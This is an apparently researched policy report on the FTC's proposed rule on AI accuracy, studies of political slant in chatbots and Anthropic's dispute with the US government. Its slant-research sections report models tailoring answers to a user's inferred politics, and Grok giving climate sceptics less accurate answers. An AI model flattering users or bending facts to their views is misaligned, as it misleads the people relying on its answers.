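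The order extended the argument about bias to state laws. In it, Trump wrote that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination could "force AI models to produce false results", as quoted in Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026). He directed the FTC's chairman to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require companies to alter a model's "truthful outputs".

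The original Colorado law, passed in 2024, gave AI companies broad duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination. These duties covered disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group without good reason. Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, according to Inside Privacy (2026).

In a joint comment to the FTC, the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) described the new law. From January 1, 2027, it will cover automated systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Developers must supply documentation, and organisations that use the systems must notify the people affected. If someone sues under existing discrimination law, a court can divide the blame between the developer and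 the organisation, but the developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or otherwise provided for. The law does not specify how chatbots must answer questions about history or politics.

### How the FTC could call hidden steering deception

The FTC voted 2–0 on July 1, 2026, to propose its policy statement. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices by most businesses. Under the FTC's usual test, as described in Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's decision about the product.

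The FTC claimed that AI companies have told customers, "explicitly and implicitly", that their models aim to do what users ask as accurately as the technology allows. It reasoned that a company misleads those customers if it secretly trains its model to serve another aim. The FTC distinguished this from hallucinations, which are errors caused by technical limits. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, the FTC also accepted that models have to balance goals such as brevity and accuracy, and that users sometimes want fiction.

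Suppose a company sells employers a model that predicts which job applicants will stay for at least two years, and advertises it as the most accurate available. The model has learned that people with gaps in their work history tend to leave sooner. Women have more such gaps, so it recommends fewer women. The company fears that a rejected applicant in Colorado will sue and that a court will hold it partly responsible, so it retrains the model to ignore the gaps. The share of correct predictions falls from 80% to 77%. The company tells nobody and keeps running the same advertisement.

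Under the FTC's theory, the advertisement meets all three parts of the test. It is misleading because the model now gives up some of the advertised accuracy to lower legal risk. An employer would be reasonable to believe it. The change is material because the employer is paying for accurate predictions and might have bought a rival's product had it known about the change. The FTC does not accept trying to comply with Colorado law as a defence.

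The company could keep the retrained model if it told customers about the change. It might state on the product page and beside each set of results that the model ignores employment gaps to reduce the risk of discrimination, and that this makes its predictions slightly less accurate. A sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough, nor would a single notice that later advertising contradicted. Arnold & Porter found it unclear whether a general statement that a model complies with anti-discrimination law would be sufficient.

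This remedy weakens the FTC's case against Colorado. The commission argued in its announcement of the proposal (FTC, 2026) that federal law displaces conflicting state law. The plainest conflict arises when a company cannot obey both laws, but the company in the example can obey both by publishing a notice. Arnold & Porter suggested that the FTC might instead call Colorado's law an obstacle to federal policy, because it pushes developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. That would be difficult to show, because the revised law did not order the company to retrain its model. Federal employment law has also allowed disparate-impact suits against employers for decades, so some of the same pressure would exist without Colorado's law.

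The example also works only if ignoring the gaps makes the model worse. If managers had pushed out mothers who returned to work, the company's data would exaggerate how much a gap predicts, and ignoring gaps could improve the predictions for a fair employer. The National Consumer Law Center raised this general objection in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, accusing the FTC of treating any attempt to reduce bias as a loss of accuracy. That overstates the FTC's position, which depends on the aim being hidden. But the center is right that the FTC would need evidence in each case that a correction had made the system less accurate.

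Such evidence is much harder to find for a general chatbot. An employer can check after two years who stayed, but no later event will show whether an answer about affirmative action was accurate. IAPP's *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems* points out that "accuracy" might mean matching the training data, even if the data are skewed, or matching the world. The FTC's example is a developer who secretly trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts. That would cover invented history like the Gemini images if Google had intended them, but most political disputes about chatbots concern emphasis and framing. The FTC conceded in a footnote, which the three digital rights groups quoted, that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw".

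### A proposal, not a final rule

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared as a proposal in the Federal Register on July 7, and the comment period closed on July 31. The FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026.

Even a final version would create no new legal duty. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), a law firm briefing, describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. To punish a company, the FTC would have to prove a violation of Section 5 itself. A first case usually ends in an order to stop the practice, and a company that later breaks the order can owe more than $50,000 per violation. Arnold & Porter thought an inquiry could reach beyond the largest developers to businesses that adapt someone else's model for their own customers.

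### The charge of government censorship

Many of the proposal's critics objected, as Republicans had to Biden's policies, that officials were deciding what AI models may tell people. Some were also critical of Colorado's law. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agreed with the FTC that the law threatens free speech because it pressures developers to change or withhold lawful answers, but called the FTC's own policy "censorious" and "viewpoint-discriminatory". Lukianoff, of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, had warned Congress in 2024 about a central authority that decides which ideas to permit in the name of safety, and his reasoning applies equally to one that acts in the name of accuracy.

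Cato and the digital rights groups compared chatbots to newspapers. Many viewers disagreed when Fox News called itself "Fair & Balanced," but hardly anyone thinks the FTC could have ordered it to change its coverage or admit to a bias. The three groups added that there is no neutral chatbot for a developer to distort. A newly trained model only continues text, and developers make it useful by choosing which answers to reward. The groups relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* to argue that the First Amendment protects those choices, though courts have yet to settle that for AI.

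They also argued that the FTC had taken a side. The offenders in the FTC's hypothetical examples want to correct "historical injustices" or pursue "so-called 'equity'", and none of the examples that the groups or Cato quoted involves a conservative bias. The groups contrasted this with the treatment of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. In 2025 Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and, in a separate episode, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. The groups knew of no action against xAI by the FTC or the administration, and the Defense Department awarded the company a $200 million contract shortly after the "MechaHitler" incident. The FTC had not yet published its theory of deception, but Trump signed the order on "woke AI" about two weeks after that incident, and all his examples were of progressive bias.

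Cato's most relevant example for catastrophic risk is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic rereleased the model in 2026 with stronger safeguards after the administration had blocked its use over security concerns. The safeguards send some dangerous requests to a less capable model, which gives worse answers. Cato thought this would count as deception under the FTC's theory because it steers users away from what they asked for. A developer could defend itself by telling users about the switch, as the FTC recommends, but would have a harder time if it kept its filters secret, perhaps to prevent attackers from studying them.

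The groups' remaining objection was to jawboning. An FTC investigation is expensive, so a company may change its model to avoid one even if it expects to win in court. Under the test in *NRA v. Vullo*, the FTC's draft is closer to a threat than NIST's guide to generative AI was, because the FTC can sue the companies it addresses and has described the conduct it may punish. Republicans who thought NIST's guide was coercive have more reason to object to the FTC's draft.

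### The administration's replies

Trump answered part of this objection in the purchasing order. He wrote that the government should be slow to regulate how privately sold AI models work, but that it is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. The legal argument is strong, because an agency that wants a chatbot to answer taxpayers' questions has to decide what kind of answers it wants. The three digital rights groups conceded that the order "may well be permissible" for the government's own models. EFF still called the order "a nightmare for civil liberties" in an August 2026 post, which doesn't contradict that concession because a policy can be both lawful and bad.

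The argument applies only to the models the government buys. The Supreme Court held in 2013, in a case about grants to fight AIDS, that the government may not use funding to control what recipients say outside the programme it is paying for. An agency therefore could not make a vendor change the version it sells to everyone else. But the government's terms could still affect the public if a developer keeps one model for all its customers, as could also have happened under Biden's plan for federal AI contracts.

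The administration's best defense of the FTC's proposal is that the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. Arnold & Porter expected the FTC to make this argument, and the commission has good precedents. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when a test had put the figure at 53%. The hiring model in the example above is similar because its advertisement also makes a checkable claim.

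The reply is less convincing for the slogans that the FTC cited. Cato lists several, including that Grok is a "truth-seeking AI companion" and that helpfulness is among Claude's most important traits. No experiment could prove these false. The digital rights groups noted that the FTC offered no survey or complaint data on what users expect. They also noted that xAI openly promises "unfiltered answers", while Anthropic openly promises a model that is "safe, accurate, and secure". A customer who compares the two has some notice that developers have different priorities.

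Bilal Sayyed, a former FTC official now at the think tank TechFreedom, took a position between the two sides. Sayyed (2026) agreed that AI products have no exemption from Section 5 and thought consumers deserve to know when a developer has built a model to pursue aims other than those it advertised. He objected that the FTC had presumed a promise "no company actually made" and had applied its rule to "one set of viewpoints but not another", as quoted by TechFreedom. He thought the FTC could fix the draft by following its 1983 policy on deception. In a separate comment, TechFreedom (2026) was less hopeful and faulted the FTC for failing to explain how the First Amendment could allow the policy at all.

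A narrower rule would also address much of the complaint about forced disclosure. The digital rights groups did not want the government to make a company say that it puts ideology above accuracy. They were open to rules requiring disclosure of plain facts, such as a model's training sources or system prompt, and cited a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some disclosure of system prompts. Trump's purchasing order already accepts a system prompt as evidence of neutrality. A notice that a hiring model ignores employment gaps would state a plain fact, but a developer may well dispute a notice accusing its chatbot of favouring "equity" over truth.

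### Effects on companies

No published study appears to examine whether developers changed their models because of the purchasing order, the memo or the FTC's draft. OpenAI and Anthropic each published tests of political slant in the autumn of 2025, after the order and before the memo. Given the timing, the order may have encouraged them, but both companies also had customers across the political spectrum to reassure.

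The digital rights groups cited Meta as evidence that pressure works, writing that the company loosened its rules on hateful posts after the FTC invited complaints about censorship by social media platforms. But Meta announced its main changes in January 2025, and the FTC did not open that inquiry until February. Meta may have been trying to please the incoming administration, but it was not responding to the inquiry.

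Vought's memo could eventually lead to better evidence. Agencies must now give their staff a way to report biased answers, and they can ask vendors for the results of bias tests. Researchers could compare those results over time, but Vought did not require agencies to publish them.

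## Whether language models lean left and whether safety training is the cause

Trump's purchasing order and the FTC's draft are both based on the claim that developers have tilted their models towards progressive views. Republicans who describe AI safety as censorship also claim that safety work caused the tilt. Since 2023 researchers have tested the first claim many times by measuring political slant, the tendency of a model's answers to favour one political side. Most models lean left when given no information about the user, but the size of the measured lean depends heavily on the method, and xAI's Grok has moved to the right. The second claim has much less support. Training text and the general process of turning a model into an assistant both seem to contribute to the slant, but no published experiment appears to link the slant to training against dangerous uses, such as building weapons.

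### Political questionnaires

The oldest method is to give a model a political quiz written for people. The popular Political Compass Test asks how far the respondent agrees with 62 statements and turns the answers into an economic score and a social one. David Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 models in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024). Most of the models scored left of centre, according to the literature review in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026).

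Political quizzes require a chatbot to choose an answer, which its users rarely do. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that most earlier studies using the Political Compass Test had made models pick one of its options. Models gave substantively different answers when the researchers dropped that requirement. The answers also changed with how the researchers forced a choice and with small changes in wording. If a model would normally set out both sides of a question about regulating corporations, its forced answer is a poor guide to what its users read.

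Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tried to average out such effects by running 300 versions of the same test on eight small models in 14 languages. Most models still scored as left-libertarian. But the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all changed the scores considerably, so a score from a single run means little.

Models' answers also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the 500 survey questions that most divided the two parties. Depending on the model, answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the questioner claimed to be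 a progressive Democrat.

Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models what answer an unidentified questioner wanted to hear. On average, the models gave the answer Democrats prefer 75% of the time, and they usually described the questioner as a researcher or pollster. Some of the lean may therefore come from models tailoring their answers to a presumed academic. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the lean is real under ordinary test conditions, but conservatives who mention their politics may see little of it.

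Quizzes also test principles more than decisions. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave models a Swiss voting questionnaire and real Swiss referendum proposals. The models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire but were closest to two centrist parties on the referenda. Two models voted no on 83–94% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative, which looks more like caution than ideology. On parliamentary votes, however, *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found that leading models voted like the left or the centre and were clearly biased against right-wing conservative parties.

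The same language models can look moderate beside politicians and liberal beside the public. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and a national sample of voters. On the main partisan scale for Congress, the models were spread out between the two parties. On the scale for voters, every model was on the Democratic side. On single issues, about half of the models' positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The researchers had told the models to pretend to be voters, but most answers stayed the same without that instruction.

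### Ratings by readers of both parties

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to judge ordinary chatbot answers instead of using quizzes. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and showed the answers in pairs, without the models' names, to 10,007 people. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 ratings. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, readers thought nearly every model leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions.

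This result is probably the best evidence for the Republican complaint. The models could answer at length, so forced-choice questions cannot explain it, and Democrats had no obvious motive to find a bias in their own favour.

But ratings measure how an answer looks to readers. A reader may not notice that the model left out a fact, or may see bias in an accurate statement that their party disputes. The study reduced the second problem by using topics that are mostly about values, so its results provide little evidence about slant on factual questions.

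### Paired prompts

A third method tests whether a model gives both sides the same help. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as requests for an essay favouring one party's health policy and an essay favouring its opponent's. An automated grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether the two answers were equally detailed, engaged and well supported.

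Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Refusals were rare, from almost none for Grok to 9% for Llama 4.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, though it published its prompts and did not rank its own models first. It tested Claude with a system prompt asking for even-handedness but GPT-5 without any system prompt, so the comparison may be unfair to ChatGPT. The results also depend on which model does the grading. GPT-5 and Claude agreed on 92% of pairs when both acted as graders, but differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

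High scores on this paired-prompt test do not contradict the readers' ratings. A model can write equally good essays for both parties and still give progressive answers to open questions that don't ask it to take a side, which are the kind Westwood and his colleagues used.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses a related design, with about 100 topics and five questions on each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grader looked for five faults:

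- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing without good reason

GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier OpenAI models. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed political bias. The rate among political responses would be higher, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, for example, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political responses were biased. An OpenAI model also graded the responses, using OpenAI's own definition of objectivity.

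Small tests have a further problem, which is chance. Suppose a model refuses 12 of 50 requests from one side and 3 of 50 from the other. The refusal rates are 24% and 6%, so the gap is 18 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary between repeated tests, is:

√(0.24 × 0.76 / 50 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 50) ≈ 0.069, or 6.9 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

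18 ± 1.96 × 6.9 ≈ 18 ± 13.5, or from 4.5 to 31.5 points

The test suggests that the model treats the two sides differently, but the true gap could be small or large. If the model had refused two more requests from the second side, the interval would have run from about −0.5 to 28.5 percentage points and included zero. With 500 requests per side and the original refusal rates, the interval would narrow to between 13.7 and 22.3 points.

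Even that calculation assumes that the requests are independent and well matched. Ten requests about abortion provide less information than ten requests on different subjects. If one side's list contains more requests for false medical claims, a larger sample will not correct the mismatch. Vought's memo lets agencies ask vendors for results from paired prompts, and an agency that does so should also ask for the prompts and how many there were.

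### Results for 2026 models

The most detailed test of recent models varied both the question and the user's politics. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six models. In most of them, the user revealed a political view through small talk, asked a direct question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for an answer. Timoneda counted an answer as taking no position if the model declined to give a view or described both sides without endorsing either. Two other common designs would have missed much of what he found, because one records only explicit refusals and the other treats a refusal as a moderate opinion.

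| Model | Abortion answers that took no position | Average position when it took one, from the lowest user group to the highest (10 = legal in all cases) | Average answer on climate change to strong sceptics (10 = scientific consensus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate overall | 9.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 | 10.0 |
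| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | None taken | 9.5 |

GPT fits the Republican complaint best. It gave liberals strongly pro-choice answers and strong conservatives a compromise, and its answers to users who had revealed nothing averaged 6.8. Claude mostly took no position, as Anthropic intends, but it took one in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of those to everyone else. Some of these positions were liberal and some conservative, so Claude treated users unequally but showed no clear lean.

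Grok leaned the other way, moving towards conservative users on abortion but giving liberals centrist answers. Only Grok's answers on gun control, which the user had not mentioned before, followed the user's views on abortion. Timoneda had run the same script on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before the main study. When that version took a position, it agreed with users on both sides, scoring 9.2 with strong liberals. Counting refusals as moderate hid the change between versions, because the average for each was then close to 5.

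xAI's leaders had presented Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, so the new pattern fits the company's aims, though Timoneda could not tell whether xAI intended it. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* likewise found that Grok was the only one of seven chatbots that had changed much as politics in Washington shifted. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of 107 proposals from Sweden's 2026 election, Grok's positions were the least like those of the other five models. It opposed adding a third legal gender, which the others favoured on average.

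Grok's models were on average the most conservative that Aldahoul and colleagues tested, but they too fell on the Democratic side of the scale for voters. xAI also uses Grok to write an online encyclopedia, Grokipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) gives the example of Ohio's governor signing an abortion ban. Wikipedia reports the event neutrally, while Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate".

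Timoneda tested five topics in one language, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the answers, and could compare positions only in the minority of answers where most models took a position. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have since released newer models, so these results may not describe their current ones.

### Training text and fine-tuning

A newly trained "base" model only continues text. Developers fine-tune it into an assistant, usually by training it on example conversations and then rewarding the kinds of answers that people, or models used in their place, rate highly. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning should show whether a slant was already in the base model or came from fine-tuning.

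Most such comparisons point to fine-tuning. In *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), base models scored close to zero for bias, and their fine-tuned versions scored further left. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three base models with their fine-tuned versions, using the same survey questions they had used for voters. The base models were mostly near the political centre, while all three fine-tuned versions were close to the average strong Democrat. The shifts ranged from 1 to 3.4 points on a scale from about −5 to +5.

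But base models are hard to test because they often don't answer the question. Rozado found in 2024 that their scores were mostly indistinguishable from those of random answers, which land near the centre. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), he warned that fine-tuning may therefore seem to create a slant that was already there but hidden by noise. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped a fourth model because its base version supported everything or opposed everything, depending on which option came first. The three they kept gave mostly the same answers in either order, so noise probably does not explain the whole shift.

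*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) examined free-form text from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The base version continued each prompt in the voice of its likely author. Its text described abortion access as "a right, not a privilege" in one case, but in another claimed that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people". The fine-tuned version produced balanced summaries of political topics. Tam suggests that the left lean found in earlier studies may come from their use of forced-choice questions. That may be true of this model, but it cannot explain why readers from both parties saw a slant in free-form answers from nearly all of the 24 models that Westwood and his colleagues tested.

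Training text is the other main suspected cause. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the text used to train three openly documented families of models. Only about 5% of the documents used to train the base models were politically engaged, but among these there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The balance of opinion in the text correlated strongly with the models' positions across eight policy areas (0.88 on average). One base model, OLMo 3, already leaned in the same direction as its fine-tuned versions, though less consistently.

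Ceron and colleagues also found that the text used for fine-tuning was more lopsided, at 6.28 to 1 for example conversations and 4.46 to 1 for the ranked answers used in the next stage. So even where fine-tuning moves a model left, the cause may partly be the text in those examples rather than a rule that anyone wrote. The evidence is a correlation across only eight policy areas, and the study did not test whether changing the text would change the model's answers. Still, the most plausible reading of these studies together is that a model's political lean comes from the text, and fine-tuning makes the model express that lean more consistently.

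### Human raters and developers' instructions

Human raters could add to the slant if they prefer progressive answers. Developers often use the raters' rankings to train a reward model, a second system that scores the assistant's answers during fine-tuning. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested three existing reward models, all trained on human preferences, on 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements about the same topics. All three gave higher scores to the left-leaning statements on average.

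Fulay and colleagues then trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones, using scientific and everyday facts and removing the little political material they found. These models also scored left-leaning statements higher in 11 of 12 cases, so the raters' political preferences cannot be the whole explanation. The base models may have picked up associations from their training text, but the researchers did not find the source of the lean. They used fairly small models and political statements written by an older chatbot. The lean was strong on climate and labour unions, but on taxes the reward models scored conservative statements higher.

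None of these experiments compared Republican raters with Democratic ones, which would be the direct test. Rozado adds that raters may choose the answers they think their employer wants, so a slant can arise without anyone intending it. Raters also tend to reward agreement, which would explain why so many models shift towards the user's views.

Experiments show that written instructions can change a model's slant. In the study by Westwood and his colleagues, simply asking models to be neutral made their answers seem less left-leaning, especially to Republicans. Anthropic reports that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness. It also rewards Claude during training for traits such as answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. These instructions mostly aim to reduce slant. Their effects show that developers have some control over it, but not that earlier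 instructions caused the lean.

### Training against dangerous uses

Developers often train a model to be harmless, which can mean avoiding insults and stereotypes as well as refusing to help with a biological weapon. Fulay and colleagues note that the usual training sets combine harmlessness with helpfulness and truthfulness, which makes it hard to attribute a left lean to any one of them.

The strongest argument for a connection is Thilo Hagendorff's *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025). He argues that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left, because avoiding harm, including everyone and respecting evidence are progressive values. This is a philosophical argument rather than an experiment, and conservatives would reject its premise, since many of them oppose abortion and support strict policing to prevent harm. At most,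 his argument applies to harmlessness in the broad sense, because refusing to explain how to make nerve gas, for example, has no obvious political direction.

The little evidence on timing also counts against a connection between safety training and political lean. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a version of OLMo 3.1 through training and found no preference for harmless options in the base model. The preference appeared only when developers trained the model on ranked pairs of chat answers. Ceron and colleagues had found the political lean in a smaller OLMo model before any fine-tuning. The two models differ in size and version, and neither study examined the link directly, but the lean seems to start earlier than the preference for harmless answers.

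OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all have safeguards against helping with biological weapons, yet on abortion GPT leaned liberal, Claude mostly declined to take a side and Grok leaned conservative. Safeguards of this kind evidently do not determine a model's politics, though they could still have a small effect. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning one base model twice, with and without examples of refusing dangerous requests, and comparing the political slant of the two versions, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

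Federal AI policy is also unlikely to have started the leftward slant. Researchers had already placed ChatGPT on the libertarian left in January 2023, six months before the first companies made their commitments to the White House and nine months before Biden signed his order. Federal pressure could have strengthened the slant later, but none of these studies tested for that.

### When neutrality and accuracy conflict

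These tests may count some accurate answers as political slant. Many questionnaires treat agreeing that human activity is warming the planet as a left-leaning answer, because the parties in the United States disagree about it. A model that reports the scientific evidence correctly will therefore score as more liberal than one that takes a position midway between the parties.

In Timoneda's results, four of the six models told strong climate sceptics almost exactly what they told everyone else. Gemma stayed close to the evidence when it answered, but took no position in nearly half of its replies to sceptics. Grok did accommodate sceptics, scoring 9.6 out of 10 with users who had revealed nothing and 6.8 with strong sceptics. In roughly a quarter of its answers to sceptical users, it called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Those users might have rated Grok as the least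 biased of the six, although it gave them the least accurate answers.

Accuracy and balance can also conflict when the evidence is unwelcome to the left. Nuclear power has caused far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal, and a model that hid this to avoid offending environmentalists would also be giving up accuracy for balance. Tests that use paired prompts can reward the same mistake, because a grader that expects equally strong evidence for both sides will mark a model down when the evidence is unequal. Anthropic tries to avoid this by asking Claude to present several perspectives only where there is no empirical or moral consensus, but someone must then decide where a consensus exists. Applying the two principles in Trump's purchasing order, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, requires the same judgement.

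Accuracy is a much weaker defence on questions of value. No measurement can settle whether abortion should be legal or how much the rich should pay in tax, so a model that consistently favours one answer is politically slanted. The readers in the study by Westwood and his colleagues saw a left lean mostly on questions of this kind, and a developer could reduce it without misstating any facts.

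## How Anthropic came to be called a partisan company

Tests of political slant gave little reason to single out Claude as unusually progressive. Yet in February 2026 Trump called its developer, Anthropic, a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and have presented it as especially concerned with catastrophic risk. Its critics have complained, often all at once, that the company is politically progressive, that it seeks rules that would hurt its competitors, and that it refuses lawful government uses of its models. Any of these complaints could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

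### Sacks and regulatory capture

The dispute with the White House became prominent in October 2025, after Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory (quoted in Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, responded on October 14. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightened people to get rules that suited it. He also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was harming start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

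Andreessen, Cruz and Vance had already suggested that large AI companies wanted regulation to keep out smaller ones. Sacks applied the argument to Anthropic by name. The company had supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols, and had opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic and the administration were "extremely lined up" in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

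Amodei, the company's chief executive, published a longer reply a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, an exemption Anthropic had proposed in an early form. He preferred a single federal standard, but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. The exemption resolves most of the complaint about start-ups, but not the question of motive, because a law that makes large developers publish safety protocols adds little work for a company that already publishes its own. Still, Sacks exaggerated Anthropic's influence. Colorado's 2024 law, for example, dealt with algorithmic discrimination rather than the catastrophic risks that Anthropic emphasised, and senators of both parties rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

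Sacks had separately accused Anthropic of making "woke AI", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Amodei cited two studies in reply. One, from the conservative Manhattan Institute, had found Claude less biased than most of its main rivals. In the other, the survey by Westwood and his colleagues, readers rated many other companies' models as more slanted than Claude. These studies undercut the claim that Claude was uniquely biased, but not the claim that it leaned left. Amodei accepted that no model is balanced in every reply. Anthropic published its own test of political slant a few weeks later.

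Critics also pointed to the company's staff. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security, had worked on Biden's National Security Council. A Fox News headline, reproduced by the Maryland radio station WFMD, included the phrase "Democratic ties" in reference to Anthropic. Amodei answered that the company had hired people from both parties and had former senior Trump officials on an advisory council. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards.

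Anthropic's work for the government fits poorly with the image of a company opposed to Trump. By October 2025 it had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million and had offered Claude to federal agencies for $1. In July it had published a response welcoming much of Trump's AI Action Plan, including the plan's proposals on safety testing, while asking for strict export controls and transparency rules. Amodei's reply quoted Vance with approval. But *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, had defended the company. His support was unlikely to reassure Republicans.

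### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic was already negotiating with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California later set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

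Amodei (2026) explained both refusals in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei conceded that some of this surveillance might be legal, but only because the law had not caught up with AI. He thought that weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement might one day be essential to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to control them.

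Anthropic was therefore, by Amodei's own account, refusing uses that might be lawful. The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use but insisted on unlimited access, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Its strongest argument was that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had told officials in December that they would have to call the company in real time if they wanted an exception.

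On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called his concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Biden had used the same act to require safety reports. Amodei called Hegseth's threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

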